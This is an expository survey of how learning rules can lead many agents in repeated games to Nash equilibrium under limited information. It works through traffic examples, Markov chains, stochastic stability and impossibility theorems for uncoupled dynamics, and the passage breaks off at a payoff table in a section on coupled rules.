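# Designing learning rules that lead many agents to equilibrium with limited information

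## Games, equilibrium and learning rules

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how decision-makers who face one another repeatedly adjust their choices based on experience. Economists developed much of it to explain how people and firms behave. Control engineers have since used it to design systems of many separate decision-makers, such as robots, sensors or network routers. Someone has to write the rule that each of these agents follows, which is hard when each agent sees only a small part of what happens.

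Every morning, thousands of drivers each choose a road into town, and each learns only how long their own trip took. That time depends on how many others chose the same road, but the driver doesn't see their choices or know how the road slows down as it fills. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) gives this example, along with routing data packets and tuning factories, of situations in which an agent can only try actions and measure the results. The results are hard to interpret because the other agents are experimenting too. A driver who takes the same road on Monday and Tuesday may get two different times.

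Now suppose a program chooses the road for each car. The designer must write one rule for each agent that uses only what the agent can observe, so that their joint behaviour settles at an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Games and equilibria

A finite game consists of agents numbered 1 to n, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function U_i for each agent i. A joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) lists one action for every agent, and U_i(a) is the number agent i receives when the agents play a. The usual notation splits a joint action into a_i, agent i's action, and a_−i, the actions of all the other agents, because the analysis often considers changes by a single agent.

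Take two drivers and two roads. The north road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two. The south road takes 15 minutes with one car and 25 with two. Each driver's payoff is minus the travel time, with driver 1's payoff written first:

| | Driver 2: north | Driver 2: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: north** | −20, −20 | −10, −15 |
| **Driver 1: south** | −15, −10 | −25, −25 |

If both drivers take the north road, driver 1 can cut the trip from 20 minutes to 15 by moving to the south road. South is then a better reply, meaning it raises driver 1's payoff given what the other driver does. A best reply is an action that gives the highest possible payoff given what the others do. With only two roads, any better reply is also the best one. If a third road always took 18 minutes, moving to it would be a better reply but not a best reply, because it would be faster than staying on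 the north road but slower than taking the south road.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action a* in which every agent's action is already a best reply:

U_i(a*_i, a*_−i) ≥ U_i(a_i, a*_−i) for every agent i and every action a_i open to it.

The two-road game has two such equilibria, each with one driver on each road. The driver on the south road spends 15 minutes and would spend 20 on the north road. The driver on the north road spends 10 minutes and would spend 25 on the south road. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that an agent who switched alone would be worse off.

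Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gives a small game as an example of an unstable equilibrium. Two agents each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise. Both choosing b is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing alone, but it is not strict because neither loses by changing. If one agent plays a even once in a thousand rounds, a becomes the better choice for the other. This equilibrium is a poor target for a learning rule, since any agent that sometimes tries alternatives can leave it without lowering its payoff.

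Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so in every joint action the loser would do better by switching. An equilibrium then requires mixed strategies, in which each agent assigns a probability to each of its actions and cares about its average payoff. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both agents play heads with probability one half.

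The two drivers also have a mixed equilibrium. If driver 2 takes the north road with probability q, driver 1's trip takes an average of 20q + 10(1 − q) minutes on the north road and 15q + 25(1 − q) on the south road. These times are equal at q = 3/4, so if each driver independently goes north with probability 3/4, neither can do better by changing. Each then averages 17.5 minutes, which is longer than the slower trip in a pure equilibrium.

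Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. His proof defines an operation on any set of mixed strategies. For each action, the operation calculates how much the agent would gain by switching to it, counting a loss as zero. It adds that gain to the action's probability, then rescales each agent's probabilities to sum to one. The operation is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. In that set, each agent uses at least one action that does no better than the agent's average payoff. That action has a gain of zero, so rescaling would shrink its probability if any of the agent's other actions had a positive gain. All the gains must therefore be zero, which makes the strategies an equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that repeating the operation leads to an equilibrium, so the proof does not show a designer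 how agents might reach one.

### Repeated play and learning rules

In repeated play, the agents play the same game at stages t = 0, 1, 2, …. At each stage, they all choose actions at the same time and each receives its payoff. A learning rule for agent i is a function F_i that maps everything the agent has observed up to stage t − 1 to p_i(t), the probabilities with which it picks its actions at stage t. What the agent observes varies widely and matters more than any other feature of the rule. The next section covers it.

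Under one simple rule, each driver chooses the best reply to the road the other driver took the day before. Suppose both start on the north road. On the second day both switch to the south road, where each takes 25 minutes. On the third day both switch back, and they keep switching together forever. If they had started on different roads, they would have been at an equilibrium from the first day and stayed there.

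Adding inertia repairs the rule. Each driver repeats yesterday's road with some probability, here one-half, regardless of the calculation. When the two are on the same road, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them moves, and once they are on different roads neither wants to move again. The chance that they are still on the same road after ten days is 1 in 1,024.

Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, points out that most theories of learning assume a fixed environment, in which an agent can find out over time which actions work. In a game, the environment consists of other learners, so it changes as they learn. Depending on the game and the learning rule, play may converge to an equilibrium, favour some equilibria over others, fail to converge, or become chaotic.

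### Markov chains

The argument about the two drivers was already an argument about a Markov chain, and most of the proofs in this field take the same form. A Markov chain is a process that moves among a set of states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. These are its transition probabilities. With two states, "together" (both drivers on one road) and "apart", the rule with inertia gives:

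| | to together | to apart |
|---|---|---|
| **from together** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **from apart** | 0 | 1 |

A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Every chain with finitely many states has at least one recurrent class and ends up in one with probability 1. Here "apart" is a recurrent class by itself, while the chain eventually leaves "together" for good. Without inertia, the joint actions "both north" and "both south" would also form a recurrent class, with no equilibrium in it. A typical convergence proof shows that every recurrent class of a rule consists of a single equilibrium.

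Suppose the drivers make occasional mistakes, so that from "apart" there is a 2 per cent chance of ending up on the same road the next day. The chain can then reach either state from the other, so neither is final. The probabilities of the two states settle towards the stationary distribution, which one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. If x is the stationary probability of "together", the flow out of that state, 0.5x, must equal the flow into it, 0.02(1 − x), so x = 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. If the drivers start together, the chance that they are apart is 50 per cent after one day, 74 per cent after two and about 86 per cent after three, and it climbs towards 96.2 per cent.

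That convergence requires two conditions, and both hold here. The chain must have only one recurrent class, or else its long-run behaviour depends on where it starts, and it must not cycle through its states with a fixed period, as the drivers without inertia did. If the chance of a mistake falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the drivers are apart 99.6 per cent of the time in the long run. Several rules in later sections rely on this effect, but they use deliberate experiments instead of mistakes and have far too many states for anyone to solve the equations by hand.

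Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, observes that if each agent's rule needs only a finite memory, the whole system is a Markov chain with finitely many states. Each state must include everything the agents remember. For the drivers that is yesterday's roads, but it could be the roads from the last twenty days, or each driver's favourite road and the time they expect it to take. This does not cover rules that store an ever-longer history, which need other methods of proof.

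### What the designer chooses

An engineer who builds the agents chooses each agent's payoff, which is the number its program tries to raise, and the learning rule the program uses to try to raise it. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, organise the subject around these two choices.

Suppose the two cars are delivery vans owned by one company. The company could set each van's payoff to minus its own travel time or minus the total travel time of both vans. The pure equilibria of the two-road game are the same either way. But with the second payoff, each van needs to know the other's travel time, which it cannot measure with its own clock. The choice of payoffs can therefore make some learning rules unusable.

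Because of such interactions, designers have often worked out payoffs and rule together for a single application. *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control* (Gopalakrishnan, 2010) proposes separating the two jobs by fixing a class of games in advance. The payoff designer must ensure that the resulting game belongs to the class, and the rule designer must ensure that the rule works on every game in it. Any such payoffs can then be used with any such rule. Gopalakrishnan compares this to the internet protocol, which lets many applications run over many kinds of physical network because they all use one narrow standard. Most designers have used the class of potential games, in which a single function records every agent's gain from changing its own action. The drawback is that designers can no longer use payoffs outside the class, however well they might suit the application.

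Gopalakrishnan notes that economic systems inherit their decision-makers, whereas engineering systems design them. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* (Shamma, 2009) classes traffic, auctions, voting and the growth of conventions under a descriptive agenda, and data routing, mobile sensors and teams of autonomous vehicles under a prescriptive one. An economist who proposes that drivers follow best replies with inertia is making a claim about drivers, which observations of drivers can refute. An engineer who installs the same rule in routing software makes no such claim, so the rule can be good engineering even if it is absurd as psychology. It is judged by the information, messages and computation it requires at each stage, and by the results it delivers, including how fast it delivers them.

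The borrowing works because in both kinds of system, as Marden and Shamma (2015) note in *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, collective behaviour comes from many connected decisions. The two aims also overlap in practice. Where human drivers share roads with autonomous cars, Shamma notes, the designer programs some of the agents and has to predict the others.

### Why not a central computer, and why equilibrium

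Writers most often cite size as the reason not to have one computer work out a good joint action and send each agent its part. One example in Shamma's slides has 100 vehicles choosing among 10 parallel roads, which makes 10^100 joint actions. Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, says that the amount of information involved in routing over a large network makes central processing infeasible.

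Counts like 10^100 overstate the difficulty, though. If the vehicles are interchangeable and the computer knows how each road slows with traffic, it can place them one at a time, each on whichever road would then be quickest for it, and the result is an equilibrium. Size is also a problem for rules that the agents run themselves. In fictitious play, an old and much-studied rule, each agent tallies how often every other agent has chosen each action and plays a best reply to those frequencies. Marden objects that with many agents, each would have to watch all the others and average over their possible joint actions at every stage.

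A stronger reason not to use a central computer is that it may lack the information it needs. The mobile sensors that Marden and colleagues describe can communicate with their neighbours but have no information about where the remaining sensors are, and there may be no channel through which a central machine could collect the positions or send back orders. The payoff functions may also be unknown. In a factory, nobody may know how output depends on the operating policy until the factory runs under that policy, so a central computer would have to experiment just as the agents do. A system with one decision-maker also stops if that decision-maker fails.

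Distributed learning is no more powerful than central computation, because a single machine with the payoff functions could simulate the agents and their rules. Shamma reports that computing an equilibrium is intractable for games in general, so no set of local rules should be expected to find one quickly in every game. This is one reason to focus on special classes of games.

Equilibrium is the usual target because agents that act only to raise their own payoffs will stay there once they reach it. Gopalakrishnan writes that a pure equilibrium serves as a stable operating point in a distributed system. Each agent can also check its own part of the equilibrium condition without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

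An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for the agents. In another of Nash's examples, two agents would get 1 each if both played their first action, but either could then switch and get 10 while the other lost 10. The only equilibrium gives each of them −1, and a learning rule that worked perfectly would lead them to it. A designer can partly avoid this problem through the choice of payoffs. Marden and colleagues, for instance, construct road tolls that make the best traffic pattern an equilibrium. They add that worse equilibria may remain, in which case the outcome depends on which one the learning rule reaches.

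## What agents can observe and what counts as convergence

A claim that a learning rule leads to equilibrium is incomplete unless it specifies what each agent observes and what "leads to" means. Young (2006), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, finds only a fine line between what agents can and cannot learn. Its position depends on how much information they have, how closely they optimise, which form of convergence the analyst wants and which outcomes count as success. Two theorems about the same games can therefore seem to contradict each other when they differ only in these details.

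### Five levels of information

The levels differ in what goes into the function F_i that gives agent i's action probabilities p_i(t). At the top, each agent knows the whole game:

p_i(t) = F_i(a(0), …, a(t−1); U_1, …, U_n)

With this much knowledge, the agents can all compute the same equilibrium and move towards it, so they have little left to learn. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics*, mention a dynamic of this kind for games with a single equilibrium. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, object that anyone could tailor such a rule to each game, so the research would be little more than a theory of equilibrium selection.

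An uncoupled rule drops the other agents' payoff functions but keeps their actions:

p_i(t) = F_i(a(0), …, a(t−1); U_i)

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent that has the same payoff function in two games, and sees the same history in both, behaves the same way in both. Fictitious play is uncoupled because each agent needs only its tallies of the others' actions and its own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, point out a loophole. If a rule can change with the date, an agent could spend the first T stages encoding its payoff function in its actions, and the others could decode it. They therefore concentrate on stationary rules, which ignore the date.

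At the third level, an agent no longer sees the others' actions. It learns what each of its own actions would have paid at each past stage, whether it played that action or not:

p_i(t) = F_i({U_i(b, a_−i(0))}, …, {U_i(b, a_−i(t−1))}), with b running over all of agent i's actions

The agent also remembers which actions it took. *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) uses the term oracle information for knowing what payoff the agent's other actions would have given. A driver could get this from a traffic report, but only if the report accounted for the driver's own car. Suppose two drivers are on different roads, and the one on the south road, who took 15 minutes, hears that the north road took 10. Moving there would raise its time to 20 minutes, so a driver who switched because of the report would leave an equilibrium.

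Regret matching uses oracle information. An agent's regret for an action is the average extra payoff it would have received by playing that action at every past stage, with the others' actions unchanged. In the version that Young describes, the agent chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to the regrets, and chooses at random if there are none. If both drivers start on the north road, each has a regret of 5 minutes for going south, so both go south on the second day. After two days each has spent 45 minutes driving. Always going north would have taken 30 minutes and always going south 40, so the average regrets are 7.5 minutes a day for north and 2.5 for south. On the third day, each driver goes north with probability 3/4.

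A payoff-based rule uses only the payoffs the agent has received from the actions it has taken:

p_i(t) = F_i({a_i(0), U_i(a(0))}, …, {a_i(t−1), U_i(a(t−1))})

In the simple experimentation rule of Marden and colleagues, an agent repeats a baseline action, occasionally tries another, and switches to it if the payoff is higher. Such an agent doesn't need to know that other agents exist. Agents can also use experiments to replace some of the information they lack. Talebi describes a form of regret matching in which an agent uses the stages where it played an action to estimate the payoff that action would have given at other stages. Experimenting takes time, and each experiment also changes the payoffs that the other agents are trying to measure.

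At the lowest level, the received payoffs contain noise:

p_i(t) = F_i({a_i(0), U_i(a(0)) + ν_i(0)}, …, {a_i(t−1), U_i(a(t−1)) + ν_i(t−1)})

The terms ν_i are independent random errors with mean zero, such as delays from accidents or bad weather. Because of these errors, a single good result from an experiment is weak evidence that the new action is better. Marden and colleagues therefore designed a second rule, sample experimentation, in which each agent averages its payoffs over a long phase before it reconsiders its baseline action. In their simulation of 1,000 vehicles with noisy travel times, one phase lasted 500,000 stages.

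An agent can always ignore information, so a rule that works at one level of information also works at every level with more. Impossibility results carry over to levels with less information. For example, if no uncoupled rule with a given memory can do something, no payoff-based rule with the same memory can do it either.

### Settling for good

The strongest sense of convergence is almost sure convergence of play. With probability 1, play reaches a pure equilibrium a* at some stage T and stays there, so a(t) = a* for every t ≥ T. The two drivers who follow best replies with inertia converge in this sense. Better replies with inertia also converge in this sense in every weakly acyclic game, meaning a game in which, from any joint action, some sequence of better replies by one agent at a time leads to a pure equilibrium.

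Hart and Mas-Colell give an uncoupled rule under which play converges to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. An agent repeats its action if all the agents played the same joint action at the last two stages and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. As long as play is not at an equilibrium, at least one agent keeps picking at random, so eventually the agents happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, and from then on they all repeat it.

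They suggest that stationary payoff-based rules cannot do as well. A driver who spends 15 minutes on the south road cannot tell, without trying it, whether the north road would take 8 minutes or 20. Agents using these rules have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, and each experiment moves play away from the equilibrium.

### Being at equilibrium most of the time

The usual guarantee for agents that keep experimenting is probabilistic. Marden and colleagues prove that, for any p < 1, if the experiment rate is small enough, play at every sufficiently late stage is at an equilibrium with probability at least p. For example, the drivers with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake are very likely to be apart on any late day, but they never settle, because they leave their equilibrium after 50 days on average and have to find one again.

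Foster and Young note that a guarantee of this kind does not mean that the learning process converges. A designer can strengthen the guarantee by annealing, which means slowly lowering the experiment rate so that the probability of equilibrium tends to one. Even then, play may never settle. If the drivers' chance of a mistake on day t is 1/t, the probability that they are apart tends to one, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the mistakes never stop. If the chance is 1/t², the sum is finite and there will be a last mistake. Lowering the rate too fast is risky, however, because the agents may stop experimenting before they have found an equilibrium.

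A similar guarantee requires that, with probability 1, the long-run share of stages spent at equilibrium is at least 1 − ε. Young restates the theorem of Marden and colleagues in this form in *Strategic Learning*. The change doesn't affect the theorem, because in a Markov chain with one recurrent class and no fixed period, both the late-stage probability and the long-run share equal the stationary probability. In other processes they can differ. Suppose the two cars always take different roads, except that a software reset sends both north every hundredth day. They are at equilibrium on 99 per cent of days, but the probability of equilibrium is zero on every hundredth day, however late.

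### Stochastic stability

Proofs of these guarantees usually study what happens as experiments become rare. Let P^ε be the transition probabilities when agents experiment at rate ε, and P^0 those when they never do. The method applies if three conditions hold:

- for small ε > 0 the chain has one recurrent class and no fixed period;
- P^ε approaches P^0 as ε falls to zero;
- each possible transition has a probability that shrinks in proportion to some power ε^r.

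The exponent r ≥ 0 is the resistance of the transition. A transition that can happen without any experiment has resistance 0, and one that requires two simultaneous experiments usually has resistance 2. For each ε, the chain has a single stationary distribution μ^ε. A state z is stochastically stable if μ^ε(z) tends to a positive number as ε goes to zero.

Nash's unstable equilibrium, where both agents choose b although only (a, a) pays anything, makes a good test. Suppose each agent plays a best reply to the other's last action, keeps its own action when it is indifferent, and with probability ε does the opposite. Without mistakes, both (a, a) and (b, b) last forever. With mistakes, one is enough to leave (b, b). If one agent plays a, the other's best reply is a, while the agent that made the mistake is indifferent and stays with a. To get back to (b, b), both agents must make a mistake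 at the same stage, which has probability ε². The stationary probability of (b, b) works out at exactly ε/2:

| Chance of a mistake, ε | (a, a) | (b, b) | One agent on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 0.5% | 2% |

In the limit all the probability is on (a, a), so it is the only stochastically stable state. Although (b, b) is also a Nash equilibrium, the agents spend almost no time there. Stochastic stability can therefore show whether a rule leads agents to an equilibrium and which equilibrium it favours.

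If every stochastically stable state is a pure equilibrium, the long-run probability of equilibrium tends to one as ε falls. But a designer cannot work out from this limit how small ε has to be. In the example, a 10 per cent chance of a mistake leaves the agents at an equilibrium only 82 per cent of the time. Agents that start at (b, b) also stay there longer when ε is smaller, for about 50 stages on average when ε is 0.01 and about 500 when it is 0.001. *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* mentions a payoff-based rule for potential games, published by Marden and Shamma in 2012, whose guarantee is also a limit of this kind.

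### Frequencies that settle while play keeps moving

Mixed equilibria need a different test, because the actions at one stage do not reveal the probabilities behind them. A demanding test is whether the probabilities p_i(t) come close to an equilibrium. Foster and Young prove that they do under their payoff-based rule in every finite two-agent game. At every late stage, with probability at least 1 − ε, neither agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. Talebi reports an annealed payoff-based rule, due to Germano and Lugosi, whose probabilities converge almost surely. This rule avoids the obstacle that Hart and Mas-Colell describe because its parameters change over time.

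A weaker test compares how often each agent has played each action with the frequencies in an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell construct a rule that passes this test while play cycles forever. If the two drivers use this rule with a block of four days, each checks whether the last four days repeated the four before, and whether their own frequencies over the block are a best reply to the other driver's. If both are true, the driver continues the pattern. Otherwise, the driver picks a road at random.

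Suppose that by chance both drivers go north for three days and south on the fourth, then do the same again. Each has gone north 3/4 of the time, which matches the game's mixed equilibrium, so neither sees a reason to stop and they repeat the cycle forever. But they are on the same road every day, so their choices on any given day are not an equilibrium. The average trip takes 21.25 minutes, compared with 17.5 in the mixed equilibrium. A driver who noticed the pattern could take the empty road every day and average 13.75 minutes.

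Counting each driver's choices separately misses how often the two take the same road. If the drivers chose independently, they would both be on the north road on 9/16 of days, both on the south road on 1/16, and apart on the other 6/16. Hart and Mas-Colell change the rule so that each agent pauses its cycle at random times, which breaks the synchrony and brings these joint frequencies close to an equilibrium too. Even so, an observer who knew a driver's recent pattern could often predict the next day's road, so the driver's probabilities on a given day can still be far from the equilibrium.

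Regret matching also gives a guarantee about joint frequencies, but for a larger target set. In every game, they approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Young explains. These are probability distributions over joint actions under which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action. The synchronised drivers' joint frequencies are outside this set, since either driver could cut the average trip to 17.5 minutes by always taking the same road. The set contains every Nash equilibrium but usually many other distributions too, and the frequencies can keep drifting within it. In Talebi's example of regret matching in matching pennies, the cumulative frequencies approach the equilibrium, while averages over a moving window of recent stages remain unstable.

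The table below is organized by what agents can observe and the type of convergence, with an example of a rule and the games in which its guarantee holds. The middle column includes guarantees based on stochastic stability.

| What each agent observes | Play settles for good | Play is at equilibrium at nearly all late stages | Long-run frequencies settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payoff functions and actions | Compute an agreed equilibrium: games with a pure equilibrium | Follows from settling | Follows from settling |
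| Own payoff function, all actions (uncoupled) | Repeat after two identical stages: games with a pure equilibrium | Follows from settling | Fictitious play: zero-sum and potential games |
| Own payoff for every action (oracle) | Better replies with inertia: weakly acyclic games | Follows from settling | Regret matching: all games, but only to coarse correlated equilibria |
| Own received payoff (payoff-based) | Apparently out of reach for stationary rules | Simple experimentation: weakly acyclic games | Regret matching with estimated regrets: all games, but only to correlated equilibria |
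| Own received payoff with noise | Apparently out of reach for stationary rules | Sample experimentation: weakly acyclic games | Follows from the middle column, approximately |

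## Why no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Every rule described so far that works in all games uses random trials, memory of earlier stages, or both. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) explains why. If agents adjust smoothly, without randomness, and only in response to current strategies, no uncoupled rule leads them to equilibrium in every game, even when each game has only one equilibrium.

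### The premises

The theorem is set in continuous time. Let x = (x_1, …, x_n) be the agents' current mixed strategies. Agent i changes its own strategy at the rate

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; U_i)

This formula already contains three assumptions. The rule is uncoupled because F_i depends on agent i's payoff function U_i and on no other agent's. It is deterministic because the same inputs always produce the same change. It has no memory because F_i takes the current strategies x as input but not the history of play or the date.

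The functions F_i must also be smooth, and small deviations from the equilibrium must die out exponentially. The rule must work in every game whose payoffs differ by less than ε from those of one particular game. The theorem holds however small ε is, so it applies even when the designer knows every payoff to six decimal places.

Without uncoupledness, the agents could compute the equilibrium and move towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes nothing about rationality, so it covers any F_i, including rules that no sensible agent would follow. Earlier negative results, beginning with one by Shapley in 1964, concerned agents that move towards better replies in some form.

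The agents in this model see one another's exact mixed strategies, so each can check whether its own strategy is a best response. The theorem shows that agents can have enough information to verify an equilibrium together and still lack what they need to reach one.

### Three agents who each want to differ

Three agents each choose A or B. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. Agent i gets a_i if it plays A against B, 1 if it plays B against A, and 0 if the two actions match. Each a_i is close to 1. James Jordan introduced the version in which every a_i equals 1.

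No pure equilibrium exists, because three agents in a circle with two actions cannot all differ from the next one. If any agent played a pure strategy, the agent trying to differ from it would do the same, and so on round the circle, so at an equilibrium all three must randomise. That requires each to be indifferent between A and B. Let x_i be the probability that agent i plays A. Agent 3 is indifferent when a_3(1 − x_1) = x_1, which gives

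x_1 = a_3/(1 + a_3)

Agent 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on agent 3's payoff and not on its own. Agent 1 has the same payoff function whether a_3 is 1 or 1.1, but it should play A half the time in the first game and 52.4 per cent of the time in the second.

Suppose some uncoupled rule converges in all these games. For any y near 1/2, setting a_3 = y/(1 − y) and leaving a_1 and a_2 at 1 gives a game with equilibrium (y, 1/2, 1/2). The rule must come to rest there, so F_1 is zero at that point. Jordan's game has the same U_1, so F_1 is zero at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in that game too. Therefore, if agent 1 drifts slightly away from 1/2 in Jordan's game while the others stay there, its rule does not move it back.

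The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each agent's rate of change with respect to each agent's strategy. By this argument, its first diagonal entry, the response of agent 1 to its own displacement, is zero, and so are the entries for agents 2 and 3. Near the equilibrium, deviations grow or shrink at rates given by the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, so stability requires all of these to be negative. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and the equilibrium cannot be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

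One natural rule that fails in Jordan's game has each agent change its probability of A at a rate equal to A's current payoff advantage, so that dx_1/dt = (1 − x_2) − x_2 = 1 − 2x_2, and likewise for the others. The eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, which sum to zero. If all three probabilities start equally far above 1/2, they return to it. If they start at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.014 to 0.28 in three units of time.

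The result does not depend on mixed strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a game in which two agents each choose a point in a disk, and each wants to match a function of the other's choice. The game's only equilibrium is pure and strict, and every uncoupled rule of this kind fails there too.

### Adding randomness and memory

In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell allowed agents to randomise but let them remember only the last joint action. They found that no stationary uncoupled rule of this sort settles at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. One of their two counterexamples is small enough to follow by hand:

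| | Agent 2: α | Agent 2: β | Agent 2: γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: α** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1: β** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1: γ** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). In every other cell, exactly one agent is playing a best reply, and that agent must stay where it is. If we change the other agent's payoffs so that the current cell becomes the only pure equilibrium, a rule that always settles must keep both agents there. The first agent's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it must also stay in the original game. Since at most one agent can move at a time, they cannot both switch to γ at once. Once exactly one agent plays γ, the other is playing a best reply and cannot join it, so the agents never reach (γ, γ) unless they start there.

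With two stages of recall the argument fails, because an agent then has to stay put only after a joint action has been repeated, and the rule of the previous section succeeds. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, worked out exactly which sizes of game need the second stage. The table gives the number of past stages that randomising agents must remember:

| Size of game | Some best replies may tie | Every best reply is unique |
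|---|---|---|
| Two agents, at least one with only two actions | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents, three or more actions each | 2 | 1 |
| Three agents, at least one with only two actions | 2 | 1 |
| All larger games | 2 | 2 |

They also found that agents with slightly more memory do not need randomness. A deterministic uncoupled rule with three stages of recall settles at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, and two stages are enough if every agent has at least four actions. One stage is never enough for deterministic agents, whatever the size of the game. But rules with one stage of recall fail mainly in special games. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), best replies with inertia succeed in all but a vanishing share of games with many agents, unique best replies and a pure equilibrium.

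For mixed equilibria, the cycling rule of the previous section brings only the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no rule that looks only at the last R stages, for any fixed R, can guarantee that the agents' probabilities at each stage also converge to an approximate equilibrium. A rule with finite memory can guarantee this if it can retain information from earlier stages.

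### Agents that see only their own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell only suggested that stationary payoff-based rules cannot settle at pure equilibria. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proved the stronger result that no payoff-based rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. A designer therefore cannot get around the theorem by excluding a few games with coincidental ties.

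In the discussion-paper version, Babichenko considers a weaker goal, in which the agents may leave equilibrium from time to time but the share of stages they spend at some pure equilibrium must tend to one. He shows that no payoff-based rule with finite memory achieves this in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium. The result doesn't contradict the guarantees of Marden and colleagues, because with a fixed experiment rate that share stays below one.

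In both versions, payoff-based rules can still reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by switching. This often matters more to an engineer than the impossibility, because a driver who could save two seconds on another road is close enough to equilibrium for most purposes.

### Rules with extra variables

The 2003 theorem left open whether agents could succeed in continuous time by remembering something besides their current strategies. In the mismatching game they can. Suppose each agent reacts to where its payoff advantage is heading as well as to its present value. If g_1 = 1 − 2x_2 is agent 1's advantage from playing A, the new rule is

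dx_1/dt = g_1 + τ · dg_1/dt

which amounts to acting on a forecast of the advantage τ units of time ahead. Working through the eigenvalues shows that the equilibrium is stable whenever τ exceeds 1/4. With τ = 1/2, the deviations that used to grow by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time now shrink by the same factor. The rule is still uncoupled, since each agent tracks only its own payoffs. To estimate how fast they are changing, however, it has to store a record of them. The stored quantities add rows to the Jacobian with negative diagonal entries, so the zeros of the 2003 proof no longer fix the sum.

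Rules that add such stored quantities are called higher-order. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) proved that, in games whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions, for every isolated equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it. The proof translates the question into a control theory problem in which several controllers, each with its own partial measurements, must jointly stabilise one system. In a simulation of the mismatching game, one agent using a higher-order rule was enough, while the other two followed their payoffs.

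The guarantee is local, so the agents have to start near the equilibrium. It holds under small changes in the payoffs but not large ones. In the forecasting example, multiplying all of agent 1's payoffs by a positive number μ changes neither the best replies nor the equilibrium. But with τ = 1/2 the equilibrium is stable only if μ is greater than 1/8, so dividing agent 1's payoffs by ten makes the agents spiral outwards again. Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a linear higher-order rule of the kind they study stabilises the mismatching game, some such rescaling makes it fail.

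Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no single higher-order uncoupled rule works for every game. They constructed a pair of games such that, under minimal assumptions, any higher-order uncoupled rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one is unstable at that of the other. They also extended the positive result from pairwise interactions to finite games in general, so for each game some higher-order rule works. Someone has to match the rule to the game, and the theorems don't give the agents a way to do this themselves. Toonsi and Shamma concluded that the obstacle in the 2003 theorem was the combination of uncoupledness with a state no larger than the agent's own strategy.

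Some equilibria are reachable only by rules with a serious defect. The two drivers of the first section have a mixed equilibrium in which each takes the north road with probability 3/4. By Toonsi and Shamma's criterion, any higher-order rule of the type in their 2023 paper that stabilises this equilibrium must be internally unstable. An agent using such a rule could fail to settle on its best action even if its payoffs never changed. A designer loses little by giving up this equilibrium, since both drivers do better at either pure equilibrium.

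### Games that defeat coupled rules too

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped uncoupledness altogether. They asked whether, for a given game, any continuous deterministic rule without memory converges to its equilibria, even one built with full knowledge of all the payoffs. For the following game, the answer is no in the sense they adopt:

| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
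|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: second** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent 1: third** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

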